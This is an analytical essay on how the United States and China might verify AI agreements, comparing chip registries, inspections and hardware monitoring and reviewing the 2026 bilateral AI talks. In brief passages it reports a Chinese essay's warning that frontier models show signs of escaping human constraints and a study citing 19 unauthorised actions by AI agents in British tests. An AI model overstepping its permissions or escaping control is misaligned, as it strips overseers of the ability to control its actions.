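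Verification can be unequal too. Suppose each country wants a 95 per cent chance of discovering that the other has moved 20,000 registered units to a secret site. That number is 1 per cent of China's stock but only 0.14 per cent of America's, so the United States would need to check about 300 entries drawn at random, and China about 2,100. An equal quota of inspections would leave China with much weaker assurance, even though it would look fair. But American companies would probably complain about receiving seven times as many checks as their Chinese competitors.

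There is also an old argument that secrecy helps the weaker side. If the United States does not know exactly how far behind China is, or which data centres matter most, it will struggle more to exploit China's weakness. This gives China a reason to resist even a simple registry, though that reason weakens as outsiders learn more from satellites and sales records.

### Does hardware intrude less than inspectors?

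China has already objected to one hardware proposal. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet American export rules and sold mainly in China. In its notice, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, and its chief security officer argued publicly that kill switches would help hackers.

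Beijing may have had commercial motives, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But lawmakers did propose location verification. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes a provision of the Chip Security Act that would require advanced American-made AI chips to have a way to verify their location. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification to keep chips out of countries of concern. Congress had not passed the bill by early December 2026.

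The bill would apply to chips that the United States exports, not to American data centres, and is meant to enforce rules that China rejects. A treaty could use similar technology on equal terms, but the legislation may make that harder by convincing Chinese officials that location checks are a tool of American control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes checking who uses exported chips and for what, as well as where they are. Its methods could be technically useful for an agreement, but China might refuse them because of where they came from.

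Whether hardware intrudes less than an inspector depends on what the host wants to protect. An inspector sees the building but not the computation, and then leaves, while a network tap stays in place and handles data the inspector would never see. Software that tests private data without revealing it can reduce this exposure, as Lawfare explains. A device that reported only whether a rule had been broken could therefore reveal less than a visit, provided the host was sure it did nothing else.

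Both countries already host instruments that report to an international body. Both signed the 1996 nuclear test-ban treaty, and although neither has ratified it, both have seismic and other stations that send readings to the treaty's organisation in Vienna. Local staff run the stations, and electronic signatures reveal any tampering with the data. This experience is useful for AI, but the stations detect explosions anywhere in the world and so expose little about the host country, whereas taps in a data centre would be there specifically to monitor the host.

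The power to disable a rival's equipment has no such precedent. American and Soviet inspectors counted and measured missiles but could not switch them off. The easiest way to meet this objection is to use devices that only report. The agreement would then have to rely on other penalties, such as trade restrictions or the right to withdraw.

### The American position

At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The previous day, Trump had promised the General Assembly an "AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he meant using AI to enforce the ban on biological weapons, not checking AI itself.

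Trump's tone on AI's risks changed during the autumn of 2026. TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026) reports that in September he called concerns about AI safety a "hoax". Before meeting Xi Jinping on 24 September, he said he expected no new guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".

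The later remarks leave more room for a limited bilateral agreement, but not for a powerful international agency. Part of the American objection is about what China would do. Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Reliable verification could reduce that worry, but it would not persuade an official who wanted the United States to stay ahead.

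Some of the pressure for verification comes from the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP has since recommended that the government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. The administration has not publicly adopted the idea.

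### The Chinese position

China supports global governance of AI but attaches conditions. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for an international institution within the UN framework, respect for national sovereignty, and an equal right for every country to develop AI. The initiative opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to hold others back. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai.

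The United States and China disagree about who should be in charge. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that their policy statements conflict over the UN's role, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap. China's support for an international body may not extend to intrusive inspections, since such a body could set standards, share technology and train officials without sending anyone into a Chinese data centre.

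China's official warnings about AI have become stronger. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The risks it describes give Beijing a reason to want limits on AI, but the essay does not commit Beijing to letting foreigners check compliance.

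Chinese academics have gone further. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) cites 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during tests at Britain's AI Security Institute as evidence that such systems are hard to control. Dong works at Tsinghua University, whose scholars often take part in unofficial talks with Americans. Such articles suggest that the subject is open for discussion in China, but they are not government policy.

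### What the talks have produced

The United States and China have agreed to talk, to set up a channel for reporting incidents and, by the American account, to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. None of the published results of their 2026 talks includes verification, and the governments have not agreed to declare their chips, admit inspectors or install monitoring devices.

The talks grew out of Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry announced afterwards that the two leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments. The White House made no formal announcement at the time, though Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed the dialogue informally, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

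On 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. TechSpot quotes him as wanting to move "from opaque to more transparency". After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel.

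A notification is a kind of declaration, but each government would decide what to report, and neither would have a right to check the other's reports. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. According to TechSpot, sources say the United States nearly intercepted a Chinese ship in the spring because an AI-assisted intelligence report falsely suggested it was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the system would not require the two sides to trust each other first. Lim and Kok also point to the weak record of earlier hotlines. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials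 could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement on military decisions.

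Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. It would be exceptionally hard to verify, because a register of chips or a power meter cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. Harack and colleagues also expect detailed rules on AI in weapons to face severe political obstacles. The understanding may still have value as a public promise, but it gives the two governments no practice in checking each other.

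Tensions in the wider relationship could also interrupt the talks. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Even willing leaders would need agencies to carry out a deal. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that no agency in either country has both the authority and the expertise in frontier models. The American government's main testing centre, for example, examines models only by voluntary arrangement with the companies. An earlier dialogue began in Geneva in May 2024 but did not continue under the next American president. The paper predicts that the new talks will take at least one or two years and produce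 several narrow measures instead of a single arms-control treaty.

This shortage of expertise matters less for a chip registry than for tests of AI models. Officials do not need to understand a model to record a chip's serial number, and the American export control agency already handles chip shipment data. A registry would still need an agency with the legal power to require companies to report, and neither government has publicly chosen one.

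### A joint proposal

The most detailed joint thinking has come from researchers. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that someone can check. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI safety, published the paper on 24 November. Its 12 authors, among them Wang Dong of Peking University and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, include Americans, Chinese and researchers based in Britain.

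The paper treats oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. Judging by their names, the first seems to mean institutions examining a developer's conduct, the second technical proofs about particular computations, and the third monitoring of chips and data centres. If so, a national registry could contribute to oversight and infrastructure monitoring, while the hardware discussed earlier would contribute to proofs and infrastructure monitoring. This division is separate from the choice between national accounting and direct monitoring, because either a domestic regulator or a foreign inspector could do much of the work.

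Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding mutually acceptable arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. They present the more ambitious methods as preparation for more capable AI systems, not as terms that the two governments are ready to sign. The paper shows that Chinese and American experts can discuss verification in the same technical language. It is weaker evidence of what their governments would accept, since people willing to write such a paper together are probably more open to cooperation than the officials who would have to approve an arrangement.

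The paper's call for verification research that both countries trust has a Cold War precedent. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an underground explosion at its own test site. The results helped the two sides agree on new verification rules, and in 1990 they ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974.

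An AI version could be small. Each country might set aside a data centre with a few hundred chips and no valuable models, then let the other side's engineers install taps and try to catch staged violations. Neither government would have to reveal its real stock of chips or accept a permanent obligation. Both sides would learn which devices they could tolerate, and their engineers would have to solve practical problems, such as how to get foreign equipment through customs without either side tampering with it.

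### How each side might rank the arrangements

Neither government has publicly ranked the three arrangements, so the order in the table below is inferred from their past behaviour. It distinguishes what a government would allow at home from what would reassure it about its rival. A rank of 1 is the most acceptable.

| Arrangement | US at home | US checking China | China at home | China checking the US |
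|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registry with limited outside audits | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Direct monitoring by visiting inspectors | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The registry's position is the most certain. It leaves the host in control, which suits China's emphasis on sovereignty and American hostility to international control but also makes it the least reassuring option for the other side.

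The order of the other two, inspections and permanent monitoring devices, is much less certain. Both countries have admitted inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States also did so under the INF Treaty and New START. Neither has let a rival monitor its computers continuously. China objected when it merely suspected that American chips could do this, and the United States bars Huawei equipment from many of its own networks. Visits from inspectors therefore look easier to accept at home than permanent devices, although inspectors who lived on site might be just as unwelcome.

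The United States and China would probably prefer different ways of checking on each other. American officials already favour location checks on chips abroad, and in China they could start with the many Nvidia chips there. Chinese officials could not rely on an American company's hardware to monitor American data centres, so they would probably prefer to send inspectors. Devices that the two countries designed and made together could change both countries' preferences.

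If the rules are reciprocal, neither government can accept only a registry at home and demand stricter checks on its rival. The United States would have to admit Chinese inspectors to sites run by Microsoft or Google to be able to inspect China's. China would have to give up some of the secrecy that protects it as a weaker competitor. Each would also want to be able to stop cooperating if the other did, which is easier with inspection visits than with monitoring devices that its data centres had come to depend on.
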